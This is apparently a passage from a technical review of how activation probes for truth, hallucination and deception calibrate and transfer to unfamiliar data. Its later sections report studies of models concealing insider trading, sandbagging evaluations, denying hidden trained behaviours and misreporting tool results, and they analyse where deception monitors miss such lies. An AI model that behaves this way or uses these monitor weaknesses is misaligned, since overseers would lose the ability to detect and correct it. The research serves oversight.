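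In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment closer to a truth probe. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to predict whether an answer to a question was correct. Half of the answers were correct for training questions that the original model could handle. For questions it couldn't handle, all of the answers were correct in one version of the experiment and none were in the other. As test questions became less familiar, predictions moved towards 1 in the first version and towards 0 in the second. The model's default was therefore a confident answer learned from the labels of its unfamiliar training examples.

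Fine-tuning changes the language model itself, so a probe on frozen activations may behave differently. Still, the result suggests that the training labels for unfamiliar statements matter. The model very probably gets Marks and Tegmark's simple statements right, so a probe trained on them has few examples from which to learn to default to low confidence.

### What normalisation bounds

Many language models, including the Llama family, apply RMS normalisation before each main computation. It divides an activation by the root mean square of its entries. Without any further rescaling, this fixes the length of a 4,096-entry activation at 64, as layer normalisation does, so a linear probe's logit is

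64‖w‖ cos θ + b,

where θ is the angle between the activation and w. The logit can't exceed 64‖w‖ + |b| in size. With no offset, this limit would keep every probability below 0.9 only if the slope ‖w‖ were less than about 0.034. An activation one unit from the boundary would then get a probability of 0.51.

Normalisation also removes any effect of length. The table shows a probe with a slope of 0.5 and no offset, applied to an activation whose cosine with w is 0.1.

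| Length before normalisation | Logit from raw activation | Logit after normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 1 | 3.2 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 3.2 |

Normalising an activation just before the probe stops confidence from rising as the activation gets longer or falling as it shrinks, so an unfamiliar input can lower confidence only by changing the activation's direction.

Real normalisation layers usually also multiply each entry by a learned number, called a gain. The bound is then 64 times the length of the vector formed by multiplying each entry of w by the matching gain. The gains can vary widely. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) found that unusually large entries first appear after the first normalisation step in every model it examined.

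Many probes read activations that have not been through a normalisation layer. They usually read the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output. The probes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, for example, read this sum before the layer norm. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* reports that the length of the residual stream vector grows exponentially from layer to layer in several models. The hallucination detector in *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) does normalise the activations from each layer before using them.

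Even the raw residual stream can't grow without limit in a Llama-style model, because each layer computes its contribution from a normalised copy of the stream. But this limit doesn't prevent probes from saturating, and many already do on ordinary text.

### Two sets of probes that were too cautious

Some probes are under-confident on new data. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, trained linear probes on language models that act as judges, which compare two answers and pick the better one. The probe reads the judge's activation at the last token and estimates the probability that the verdict is correct. The researchers trained it on 4,000 verdicts from one collection and tested it on two other benchmarks, JudgeBench and RewardBench. The table shows averages over six judges and, for comparison, the confidence the judges stated in words.

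| Test data | Judges' accuracy | ECE of probe | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection as training | about 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| JudgeBench | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| RewardBench | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

Radharapu and colleagues attribute the larger error on RewardBench to the probes' conservative estimates, and argue that this caution is desirable where false positives do serious harm. However, the judges' accuracies suggest that unfamiliar inputs did not cause the low estimates. JudgeBench was also new to the probes, but the judges were right about as often there as in the training data, and the probes stayed fairly well calibrated. On RewardBench the judges were right much more often, so a probe fitted to an accuracy of about 0.66 would be underconfident.

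*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes how a change in class frequencies alone can make a calibrated classifier under-confident. Adding a constant to every logit corrects this. If the share of correct verdicts rises from 66% to 88%, and correct and incorrect verdicts each produce the same activations as before, the constant is about 1.3. A probability of 0.80 should then be 0.94.

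The probes' lower confidence also depends on how they were trained. Radharapu and colleagues minimised the squared difference between the probe's output and the label, which was 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one. They used the linear score directly as the probability, clipped to between 0 and 1. When the label is 1, squared error penalises a score of 1.5 as much as a score of 0.5, so separable data don't make the slope grow without limit as they do with logistic loss.

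Training probes for three of the judges with the logistic loss instead lowered the average ECE from 0.15 to 0.08 on RewardBench but raised it from 0.10 to 0.18 on JudgeBench. We would expect this if the logistic probes were more confident on both benchmarks.

A probe trained with squared error can still become overconfident far from its data. With one positive example (labelled 1) at x = 1 and one negative example (labelled 0) at x = −1, the best fit is 0.5 + 0.5x. At x = 10 this gives 5.5, which clipping to the range from 0 to 1 turns into a probability of exactly 1.

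The second set of probes, from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, detects high-stakes conversations, in which a mistake could cause serious harm. The probes were trained on synthetic texts, and the paper plots their calibration curves on six other datasets. A calibration curve plots the actual share of positive examples against the probe's estimated probability, so perfect calibration falls on the diagonal. The curves lay mostly above the diagonal, which means conversations were high-stakes more often than the probes estimated.

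These probes give probabilities that are too low, which makes them under-confident on some conversations and overconfident on others. If a probe gives a group of conversations a 0.8 probability of being high-stakes and 90% of them are, it is under-confident. If it gives another group a probability of 0.1 and 30% of them are high-stakes, it is overconfident, because it is 90% confident in "low-stakes" but right only 70% of the time. A single offset that is too low could produce both errors. Underestimating the probability is the more dangerous direction for a safety monitor, because the probe confidently labels conversations that need attention as low-stakes. To account for the miscalibration when combining the probes with a slower language model, the researchers sent that model the conversations with scores closest to the median instead of those closest to 0.5.

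Other probes were overconfident under distribution shift. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested probes on models trained on satellite images. Under heavy cloud, one model's probe had an expected calibration error of 0.400. Temperature scaling fitted on clear images left the error at 0.403.

### When true and false statements become harder to separate

Unfamiliar wording could also lower confidence by weakening the difference between true and false statements in the activations. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens in ten language models, using four datasets. They altered statements by adding typos or extra punctuation, inverting the word order like Yoda from *Star Wars*, translating them or negating them. They measured how unusual the results were by their perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns low probabilities to the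 words of a text. They checked this measure on models with public training data and found that statements with high perplexity contained word sequences that were rarer in that data.

For Llama 3.1 8B on simple factual statements, linear probes, multilayer probes and a method based on the model's own answers all started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 and got worse as perplexity rose. The same happened on the other datasets, and even for questions that the model answered correctly in their original form. For multilayer probes, separability fell most steeply in the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, and hardly at all in Gemma-3 4B.

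Perplexity doesn't explain every case. Translation into French or Spanish lowered the AUROC considerably without raising perplexity. Negation changed neither perplexity nor the multilayer probe's AUROC, which suggests that Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed on negated statements because of a problem in the trained probes rather than in the activations.

However, Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered version of the text, because they wanted to know what the activations contain, not how well an old probe transfers. Their results therefore don't show how the confidence of a probe trained only on ordinary statements would change on altered text.

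The earlier one-dimensional example, with class means of ±1, shows how different the two can be. Suppose the altered wording moves the means to ±0.2 without changing the spread.

| Probe and text | AUROC | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe, ordinary text | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| New probe, altered text | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Original probe, altered text | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
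| Original probe, altered text that also shifts every activation by 3 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

A probe trained on the altered text becomes less confident because it learns that the classes overlap there. The original probe keeps its old slope, and the activations are still spread as widely around the boundary, so its confidence falls only slightly while its accuracy drops by 26 percentage points. If the unusual wording also moves all the activations in the positive direction, the original probe classifies almost every statement as true with near certainty. The AUROC is the same in all three cases with altered text, so it can't show which one applies to a probe already in use.

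## What truth probes report on unfamiliar statements

Most tests of truth probes outside their training data measure how well the probes rank true statements above false ones. This can't show overconfidence, because an AUROC of 0.8 is compatible with any average probability. Two studies score the probabilities themselves, but both use a closely related kind of probe that predicts whether the language model's own answer is correct.

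### Right answers along the way

A reasoning model often reaches several intermediate answers in the long working it writes before replying. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a probe could use the model's activations to predict which of these answers are correct. They split the working at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", had another language model mark each intermediate answer, and trained a probe on the last-layer activation at the end of each piece. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, they searched over settings and selected a linear probe on three of the four datasets and a probe with 16 hidden units on GSM8K.

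GSM8K contains school word problems, MATH contains competition problems, AIME contains harder competition problems, and KnowLogic contains logic questions. Each cell gives AUROC, then ECE.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.08 | 0.69, 0.25 | 0.56, 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83, 0.04 | 0.84, 0.03 | 0.76, 0.28 | 0.63, 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77, 0.17 | 0.74, 0.19 | 0.81, 0.31 | 0.67, 0.07 |

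Some probes transferred well on both AUROC and ECE. The MATH probe, for example, did as well on GSM8K as GSM8K's own probe. The KnowLogic probe ranked AIME answers about as well as a probe trained on AIME (AUROC of 0.81 against 0.80), but it was much worse calibrated (ECE of 0.31 against 0.10). On KnowLogic, the GSM8K probe had a fairly low ECE of 0.10 but could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.56.

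An ECE of 0.31 can come from probabilities that are too high or too low. The paper's accuracy, precision and recall for AIME's own probe imply that only about 12% of the intermediate answers in the AIME test were correct. If the ECE compares the probability of "correct" with the share of correct answers, probabilities that are too low can contribute at most 0.12 to it, because they can't go below zero. At least 0.19 of the 0.31 must then come from probabilities that were too high.

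Even so, the average probability can't have been above 0.12 + 0.31 = 0.43. On average, the KnowLogic probe gave more probability to "incorrect", which was usually the right label. Its poor calibration isn't evidence of saturation.

The error may come mostly from a change in the proportion of correct answers, rather than from unfamiliar activations. In the KnowLogic training data, 44% of the answers were correct. If only that proportion changed, and correct and incorrect answers kept their usual scores, a rough calculation with Gaussian scores gives an ECE of nearly 0.3 on AIME. Results for a smaller model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, fit this explanation. Its KnowLogic probe was trained on data in which 21% of the answers were correct. The ECE was 0.05 on AIME, where correct answers were also rare, but 0.36 on GSM8K and 0.34 on MATH, where more than half were correct.

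### Near certainty about questions the model can't answer

*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence of overconfidence. Its linear probes predict from the question alone how likely the model is to answer correctly. Their input is the activation at the question's last token, averaged over the layers. To get the true figure, the researchers sampled 100 answers to each question and counted the correct ones.

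The probes were scored outside their training data with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true value. A perfect score is zero. Answering 0.5 every time never scores above 0.25, so a probe with a higher score does worse than that constant guess.

The probes did well on the kinds of questions they were trained on. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, their Brier scores were 0.029 on GSM8K and 0.026 on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. The table shows how probes trained on mathematics scored on SimpleQA. The last column gives the range of possible scores for always predicting the model's accuracy on the benchmark the probe was trained on.

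| Model | Probe's training data (model's accuracy) | Accuracy on SimpleQA | Probe's Brier score | Score of the fixed guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | GSM8K (96%) | 3.9% | 0.86 | 0.84–0.88 |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH (83%) | 3.1% | 0.86 | 0.64–0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K (94%) | 3.1% | 0.52 | 0.82–0.85 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | GSM8K (93%) | 1.9% | 0.60 | 0.84–0.85 |

A Brier score of 0.86 is only possible if most of the probabilities are close to 1. For gpt-oss-20b, the average predicted probability must have been at least 0.82, on questions that the model answers correctly about one time in 25. The probe is clearly confident and wrong, but this doesn't require the probe's score to have grown with distance from the training data. The fixed guess does about equally badly, so the probe may have kept predicting the success rate it learned from GSM8K, as a network that reverts to its best constant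 guess would.

A fixed guess of 0.83 can't explain the second row, because it would have scored at most 0.67. To score 0.86, the probe's typical probability (the root mean square) must have been at least 0.91. The Qwen3-8B probe was therefore more confident on SimpleQA than the model's success rate on MATH would justify even for MATH questions. We would expect this if the factual questions shifted the activations in the positive direction along w, but Yang and colleagues don't report the shift.

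In the last two rows, the probes were less confident than the fixed guess but still did much worse than a constant 0.5. Probes can also be wrongly confident that a model will fail. The gpt-oss-20b probe trained on SimpleQA scored 0.85 on GSM8K, so it gave a very low chance of success to questions that the model nearly always gets right.

gpt-oss-20b answers 65% of TriviaQA questions correctly and 96% of GSM8K questions, yet its TriviaQA probe transferred well to GSM8K. The probe scored 0.027 there, slightly better than the probe trained on GSM8K itself. Always predicting 0.65 would have scored at least 0.09, so the probe must have correctly raised its probabilities. Qwen3-8B's TriviaQA probe scored 0.24 on GSM8K, which is worse than always predicting that model's TriviaQA accuracy. A user could not have predicted from the training data that the change of subject would improve one probe's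 probabilities and worsen the other's.

Training on TriviaQA and GSM8K together reduced gpt-oss-20b's score on SimpleQA from 0.86 to 0.07. TriviaQA alone gave 0.09, and it consists of factual questions, as SimpleQA does, so the combined result is less impressive than it sounds. For Qwen3-8B, adding TriviaQA to GSM8K roughly doubled the error on MATH, from 0.068 to 0.138.

### A ranking turned upside down

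The remaining evidence is about how probes rank statements, so any conclusion about their confidence has to be inferred from geometry. This inference is fairly strong in one experiment because the ranking failed so completely.

Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on simple affirmative statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France." They tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements. But at layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on the negated statements was close to 0, so nearly every true statement scored below nearly every false one. Probes trained on the same data at the middle layers transferred well.

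The full version of Bürger and colleagues' model of truth explains this. It has two truth vectors:

activation ≈ μ + τt_G + τp·t_P.

As before, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The new factor p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. So t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement, while the contribution of t_P reverses when a statement contains "not". If the offset is right, a probe's logit is

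- τ(w·t_G + w·t_P) for an affirmative statement, and
- τ(w·t_G − w·t_P) for a negated one.

When the training data contains only affirmative statements, the logistic regression loss depends only on the sum, so training does not favor either vector. If the probe relies more on t_P, the second expression has the wrong sign.

At layer 7, t_P accounts for about 0.38 of the variance related to truth, and t_G for about 0.1. If, as a rough approximation, the two vectors are at right angles, these fractions are proportional to their squared lengths, and w points along their sum, then w·t_P is 3.8 times w·t_G. When a true affirmative statement has a logit of 6, which is a probability of 0.998, a true negated statement has a logit of 6 × (1 − 3.8)/(1 + 3.8), or −3.5, so the probe gives it a probability of only 0.03 of being true.

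By layer 12, the two vectors account for about 0.33 each. The terms then cancel for negated statements, so the logits of those statements should be near zero. In later layers t_G dominates and the logits have the correct sign again. Bürger and colleagues worked at layer 12, and Poulis and colleagues argue that the two-vector picture describes a temporary stage in the model's processing.

The AUROC alone doesn't show that those errors were confident. It would also be 0 if every true negated statement had a logit of −0.1 and every false one had +0.1, and the probe's confidence would then be only 0.52. But large logits are likely because the training set had only 1,116 statements in 4,096 dimensions. The data were therefore almost certainly separable, so the slope depended on the penalty and the number of training steps. If the slope is steep, the probe is confident when the classes are far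 apart, whichever side each class is on.

When the ranking is inverted, keeping only the most confident predictions makes accuracy worse. Temperature scaling can't help either, because it never changes the favoured label. Reversing the sign of w would correct the predictions on negated statements but make those on affirmative statements wrong.

### A direction at right angles

The direction a truth probe learns on one task is often largely unrelated to the direction that works on another. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained logistic regression probes to predict whether a model's answers were correct, using seven datasets that covered general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. For most pairs of datasets, the cosine between the two probe directions was below 0.5. The main exception was TriviaQA and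 Natural Questions, two collections of general questions, where the cosine was above 0.7 and each probe worked well on the other dataset.

They call a cosine below 0.5 "near-orthogonal", which is loose, since 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. The correlation between cosine and transfer was 0.59, so cosine explained about 35% of the variation in AUROC loss. The weighted cosine described earlier predicted AUROC much better in other experiments.

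Two other tests support the claim that the right directions differ between tasks. The researchers trained a second set of probes with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, and for most pairs of tasks, fewer than 15% of the nonzero weights were on the same entries. They also built the best probe they could for each task by combining the directions from the other six. It did worse than a probe trained on the task itself, so the task's direction was not just a mixture of the others.

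A small change to the prompt can also change the direction a truth probe learns. Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and trained new probes. For simple facts, the new directions were almost orthogonal to those learned from the bare statements, although the facts were the same.

Both papers measure transfer with AUROC, so they don't report how confident the misdirected probes were. A probe at right angles to the truth direction generally still gives probabilities well away from 0.5, because its scores depend on all variation in the activations along w, which can come from a statement's topic, length or style.

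Take activations with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and let the class means be at ±1 along the right direction. A probe with a slope of 2 then gives these results, depending on the cosine between its direction and the right one:

| Cosine | AUROC | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
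| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.78 |

Between the first and last rows, accuracy falls from 0.84 to chance while confidence falls by only 0.06. A steeper slope makes the overconfidence in the last row worse. At a slope of 3, the orthogonal probe gives 46% of the statements a confidence above 0.9 and about one in eight a confidence above 0.99, and half of these confident answers are wrong.

The example also assumes that the new task's average activation still lies on the decision boundary. Azizian and colleagues plotted the activations in two dimensions and found that the tasks formed separate clusters, and that correctness was a secondary difference within each cluster. Their plotting method doesn't preserve distances, so the plot doesn't show how far apart the clusters are along w. Any gap along w would shift all of the new task's scores in one direction and raise confidence further.

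### ProbeDrift's five settings

Papers disagree about how well truth probes transfer, partly because they test different shifts. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, built a common test called ProbeDrift and trained over 2,000 probes on it. The test data stay the same while the training data become less similar to them, in five settings:

- training data from the same dataset as the test data;
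- a mixture of other datasets, from the same task and from different ones;
- one other dataset from the same task;
- several datasets from a different task;
- one dataset from a different task.

The tasks are answering questions and summarising texts, and each probe learns from 1,800 examples.

Their measure is the prediction-rejection ratio. We discard a model's answers one at a time, starting with those the probe trusts least, and track the average quality of the answers that remain. The ratio compares the area under this curve with the areas for a random order and a perfect one:

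(area for the probe − area for random order) / (area for perfect order − area for random order).

Suppose a probe scores four answers, and from highest to lowest score they are right, wrong, right and wrong. As the lowest-scored answer is removed each time, the share of right answers among the four, three, two and one remaining is 0.5, 0.667, 0.5 and 1, which averages 0.667. A perfect order averages 0.792 and a random one 0.5. The ratio is the probe's gain over random divided by the perfect order's gain, or about 0.57. It is 1 for a perfect order, 0 for a random one, and negative if the probe tends to score wrong answers above right ones.

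| Probe and answers | Same dataset | Mixture | One, same task | Several, different task | One, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, middle layer, short | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, last layer, short | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-2-9B, middle layer, short | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, middle layer, long | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

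The probes in the table are multilayer and follow Azaria and Mitchell's design. On short answers, the ratio for Llama's middle-layer probe fell by between a quarter and three fifths when the test data differed from the training data. A score based on the model's own token probabilities, which needs no training, had a ratio of 0.57 on the same answers. The probe beat this score only on familiar data, so the researchers also tried a method that relies more on token probabilities as inputs become less familiar.

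The decline isn't steady. A single dataset from the same task was worse training data than several from a different task, so variety may matter as much as similarity. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their settings mix changes in task, subject, difficulty and answer length. The results also depend on how answers are marked. When they were marked by a language model rather than an automatic consistency score, the middle-layer ratio for Llama under shift was between 0.31 and 0.55.

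On a smaller set of tests averaged over both models, a linear probe trained by gradient descent did about as well under shift as the multilayer probe. Its ratios were 0.24 with the mixture and 0.26 with several datasets from a different task, compared with 0.29 and 0.25 for the multilayer probe. A linear probe fitted exactly, without a penalty, reached only 0.12 and 0.05. Linear probes trained on each dataset separately still worked, so the activations still contained the information. In Haller and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, unusual wording weakened even newly trained probes.

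Like AUROC, the prediction-rejection ratio depends only on how the probe ranks answers. The fall from 0.63 to 0.26 therefore shows that the probe became much worse at picking out bad answers, but not whether its probabilities became less extreme.

Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, compared 19 kinds of input for correctness probes, most of them linear. They reported AUROC and ECE on familiar benchmarks, but used AUROC to compare transfer between benchmarks. Probes on raw activations were among the best on familiar data but lost much of that advantage on new tasks. The researchers also took probes trained on short benchmark answers and tested them on individual claims in long texts about people, places and films. Some combinations of input and subject performed close to chance. The published examples of failures include confident errors, but they don't show how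 often such errors occur.

### What a 0.99 supports

In a familiar domain, a truth probe's probability of 0.99 can be accurate. Zhang and colleagues used their MATH probe, which had an expected calibration error of 0.03, to stop the model's reasoning once an intermediate answer's probability passed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the final accuracy was 88.6%, the same as without early stopping, and the model generated 19% fewer tokens.

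A low ECE alone doesn't show that the 0.99 is accurate, because it averages over all the probe's predictions, and few of them may be that high. To conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate at 0.99 is below 1%, we would need about 300 labelled statements with that score and no errors among them.

In a new domain, a probe's probability may be far too high even if nothing is wrong with its direction or the activations. Qwen3-8B answers 83% of MATH questions correctly and 3.1% of SimpleQA questions. If the two datasets differed only in this accuracy, a score that was well calibrated at 0.99 on MATH would, by Bayes' rule, correspond to a probability of 0.39 on SimpleQA. A statement with that score would still be more likely to be true than one with a lower score.

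When only the probe's offset is wrong, a single probability is uninformative on its own, but the probe can still rank true statements above false ones, as in Bürger and colleagues' test on cities. A wrong direction makes the ranking unreliable too, and if the direction is inverted, a score of 0.99 is evidence that the statement is false. A statement that is neither true nor false can also score 0.99.

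A few labels from the new domain can show which of these cases applies, even though the probability alone can't. If 0.99 were accurate there, a sample of 20 statements with that score would contain three or more errors only about once in a thousand samples. Finding three would be good reason to stop trusting the probability, but checking whether the ranking still works would take labelled statements across the whole range of scores.

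## What deception probes report outside their training scenarios

People who use deception probes usually average the probe's score over the tokens of a response and compare the average with a threshold taken from ordinary chat, rather than reading the probability computed from a single activation. The chat often comes from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers. For example, they might set the threshold at 2.3 because 1% of Alpaca responses score above it. A new response that scores 2.5 then counts as deceptive. This means it scores higher than at least 99% of the Alpaca responses, not that it has a 99% probability of being deceptive.

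When deception is rare, a probe with a low false positive rate can still be wrong about most of the responses it flags. Suppose 100 of a million chat responses are deceptive and the probe catches 95 of them. At a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags about 10,000 honest responses, so fewer than 1% of the flagged responses are deceptive.

### The original result and what its threshold guarantees

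Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their probes on pairs of contrasting instructions or on short role-play scenarios, then tested them on more realistic behaviour by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, including concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations. AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of chat unrelated to deception, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers called such probes promising, but not yet a robust defence.

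Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated this work at the UK AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the released code for setting the threshold. After they corrected it, the share of deceptive responses caught fell to 73.2%. The correction does not affect the AUROCs, which do not depend on the threshold.

A threshold set on chat limits false positives on similar chat, but in another domain the probe may still flag many honest responses or miss most deceptive ones. Suppose chat scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold of 2.33 gives a 1% false positive rate. In a new domain with the same spread, deceptive responses score 2 points higher than honest ones on average, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. If the honest responses there average 3, the probe flags 75% of them. If they average −2, it flags almost none of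 them and only 1% of the deceptive ones.

### A good ranking with no detections

Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) found an example of the second case in *The Geometry of Lies*. They trained a probe on instruction pairs at the middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested it on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that open models generated. In one dataset, the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, even though it has been shown to know it. The probe ranked these lies above honest answers with an AUROC of 0.936. But at a threshold that flags 1% of Alpaca responses, it flagged none of the 139 lies.

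The probe's ranking is less impressive than it looks, because 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge, compared with only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. Flagging every denial would give an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations, and about one random direction in 40 has an AUROC above 0.926. When Al Zami and colleagues compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", the probe's AUROC fell to 0.779. One random direction in 40 exceeds 0.733 on those replies, so the probe still had some signal, although the lies and the honest denials were replies to different questions. The result also depended heavily on the layer. A probe trained in the same way at layer 20 instead of layer 40 had an AUROC of 0.109, so it usually ranked honest answers above lies.

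Setting the threshold on honest answers from the same dataset avoids the mismatch with chat, but it still leaves many lies undetected. When the threshold flagged 1% of each dataset's honest answers, the middle-layer probe caught 32% of the lies on average. None of the six detectors compared this way caught half of the lies on any of four language models. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it can be high even if a few honest responses score above most of the deceptive ones.

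Cooney and colleagues' results suggest that a probe can fail partly because of a poor threshold and partly because of a poor ranking. They trained 13 models to have a hidden behaviour, such as inventing citations, and to deny it when asked. They kept only the lies where the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the truth. They then trained a new probe for each model using Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest responses correctly passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

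| Test | Median AUROC | Median balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lies that a prompt induced | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Lies that training induced | 0.75 | 0.52 |

If the scores in each class are Gaussian with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.75 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold. On this rough estimate, a poorly placed threshold accounts for about half of the fall from 0.85 to 0.52, and weaker ranking accounts for the rest. In one family of tests, where the models hide what they believe about the user's gender, the probe also did poorly when a prompt produced the behaviour, so training the models to lie was not the only cause.

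### Transfer between kinds of deception

A transfer matrix shows how well a probe trained on each kind of deception ranks examples of the other kinds. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) made one for each of four Gemma 3 models, using three datasets. The first contrasts instructions to answer honestly with instructions to answer falsely, the second contains role-play, and the third comes from MASK, a benchmark in which models under pressure contradict what they say elsewhere. Each cell gives the AUROC for the 4-billion-parameter model, then for the 27-billion-parameter model.

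| Training data | Instructions | Role-play | MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.998, 1.00 | 0.512, 0.460 | 0.215, 0.147 |
| Role-play | 0.874, 0.774 | 0.982, 1.00 | 0.854, 0.222 |
| MASK | 0.327, 0.402 | 0.488, 0.502 | 1.00, 1.00 |

Every probe was nearly perfect on the kind of data it was trained on. But in the larger model, the probe trained on instructions gave honest MASK answers higher deception scores than deceptive ones 85% of the time. Changing the offset can't correct this, because it shifts every score by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged.

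In the second row, a single direction learned from role-play had an AUROC of at least 0.854 on all three datasets. This suggests that Kumar's conclusion that no universal probe is possible doesn't hold for the smaller model. Training on instructions didn't produce such a direction because the probe could fit that data without one.

Kumar also tested whether using the wrong layer could explain the poor transfer. Retraining each probe at the best layer for its test data slightly lowered the average AUROC in the two largest models. But the starting averages in that analysis, 0.711 and 0.602, don't match the corresponding transfer matrices, whose cells average 0.575 and 0.418. This mismatch makes the conclusion that layers hardly matter less secure.

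In a second experiment, Kumar told the models to answer in styles such as those of a pirate, a robot or an academic. For the largest model, the probe trained only on plain instructions had an average AUROC of 0.485 across eight styles. A probe also trained on four of the styles averaged 0.983 on the other four, and Kumar attributes the first probe's failure to narrow training data. But the second probe used layer 34 instead of layer 27, and at layer 34 the probe without any style training already averaged about 0.92. Most of the improvement therefore came with the change of layer, and the extra styles added about 0.06.

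Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested more directly whether the information was missing from the activations or the probe had learned the wrong direction. They trained a probe on role-play responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on two insider-trading datasets and one on sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. They also trained new probes on the test domains using only the top 100 principal components of the role-play activations, the directions along which those activations vary most.

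| Test data | Trained on role-play | Trained on the test domain, 100 components |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading, confirmation | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The second column shows that a linear probe could largely separate honest from deceptive responses, even within the directions that matter for the role-play data. The original probe's input contained the necessary information, but the probe weighted it badly.

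The role-play labels were even enough to fit good weights once the other components were removed. Yoo and Skapars used labels from each test domain to select 8 to 15 components on average, then fitted the weights on role-play alone. This raised AUROC by 0.22 on the insider-trading reports and by 0.23 on sandbagging. When a language model chose the components from descriptions of what they seemed to represent, without any test labels, AUROC rose to 0.881 on the reports but only to 0.662 on sandbagging. The components that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activations.

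### More data and more kinds of lies

Training on more examples of the same type of lie doesn't seem to help probes detect new types. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) reports that lie probes had an average AUROC of 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on new types. Adding training data lowered the AUROC on new types by between 0.015 and 0.028 on average. This fits the geometry described earlier, because more examples of one type can make the probe better at using features that only that type has.

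*Telling FIBS* gives the strongest evidence for probes, and it used far more varied data. Its training set contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 families, including games, conversations under pressure to lie, and agents that misreport what their tools returned. In tests on agents with a secret side task, the probes kept improving as training data increased, up to the full set of about 153,000 examples. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. On the agent built from Qwen3.5-397B, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more harmful steps than a Kimi K3 monitor at a false positive rate of 1%.

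That false positive rate was measured on harmless steps in the test data itself. The comparison is fair to the probes and the monitors, but it doesn't show whether a threshold chosen in advance would still work in a new setting. In one environment, the researchers also had to ask a more specific question about hidden side tasks, because vaguer questions produced false positives in its long transcripts. They say false positives could be a problem in real use.

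Another experiment rules out wording as an explanation. Two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one was lying. With the reasoning removed, their transcripts had the same structure, yet a probe distinguished the two models with an AUROC of 0.995. It caught 94% of the lies at a false positive rate of 3%, using thresholds from the same distribution. The result shows that the information is present, but an ordinary linear probe might not find it, because this probe was a small transformer that reads many layers and tokens.

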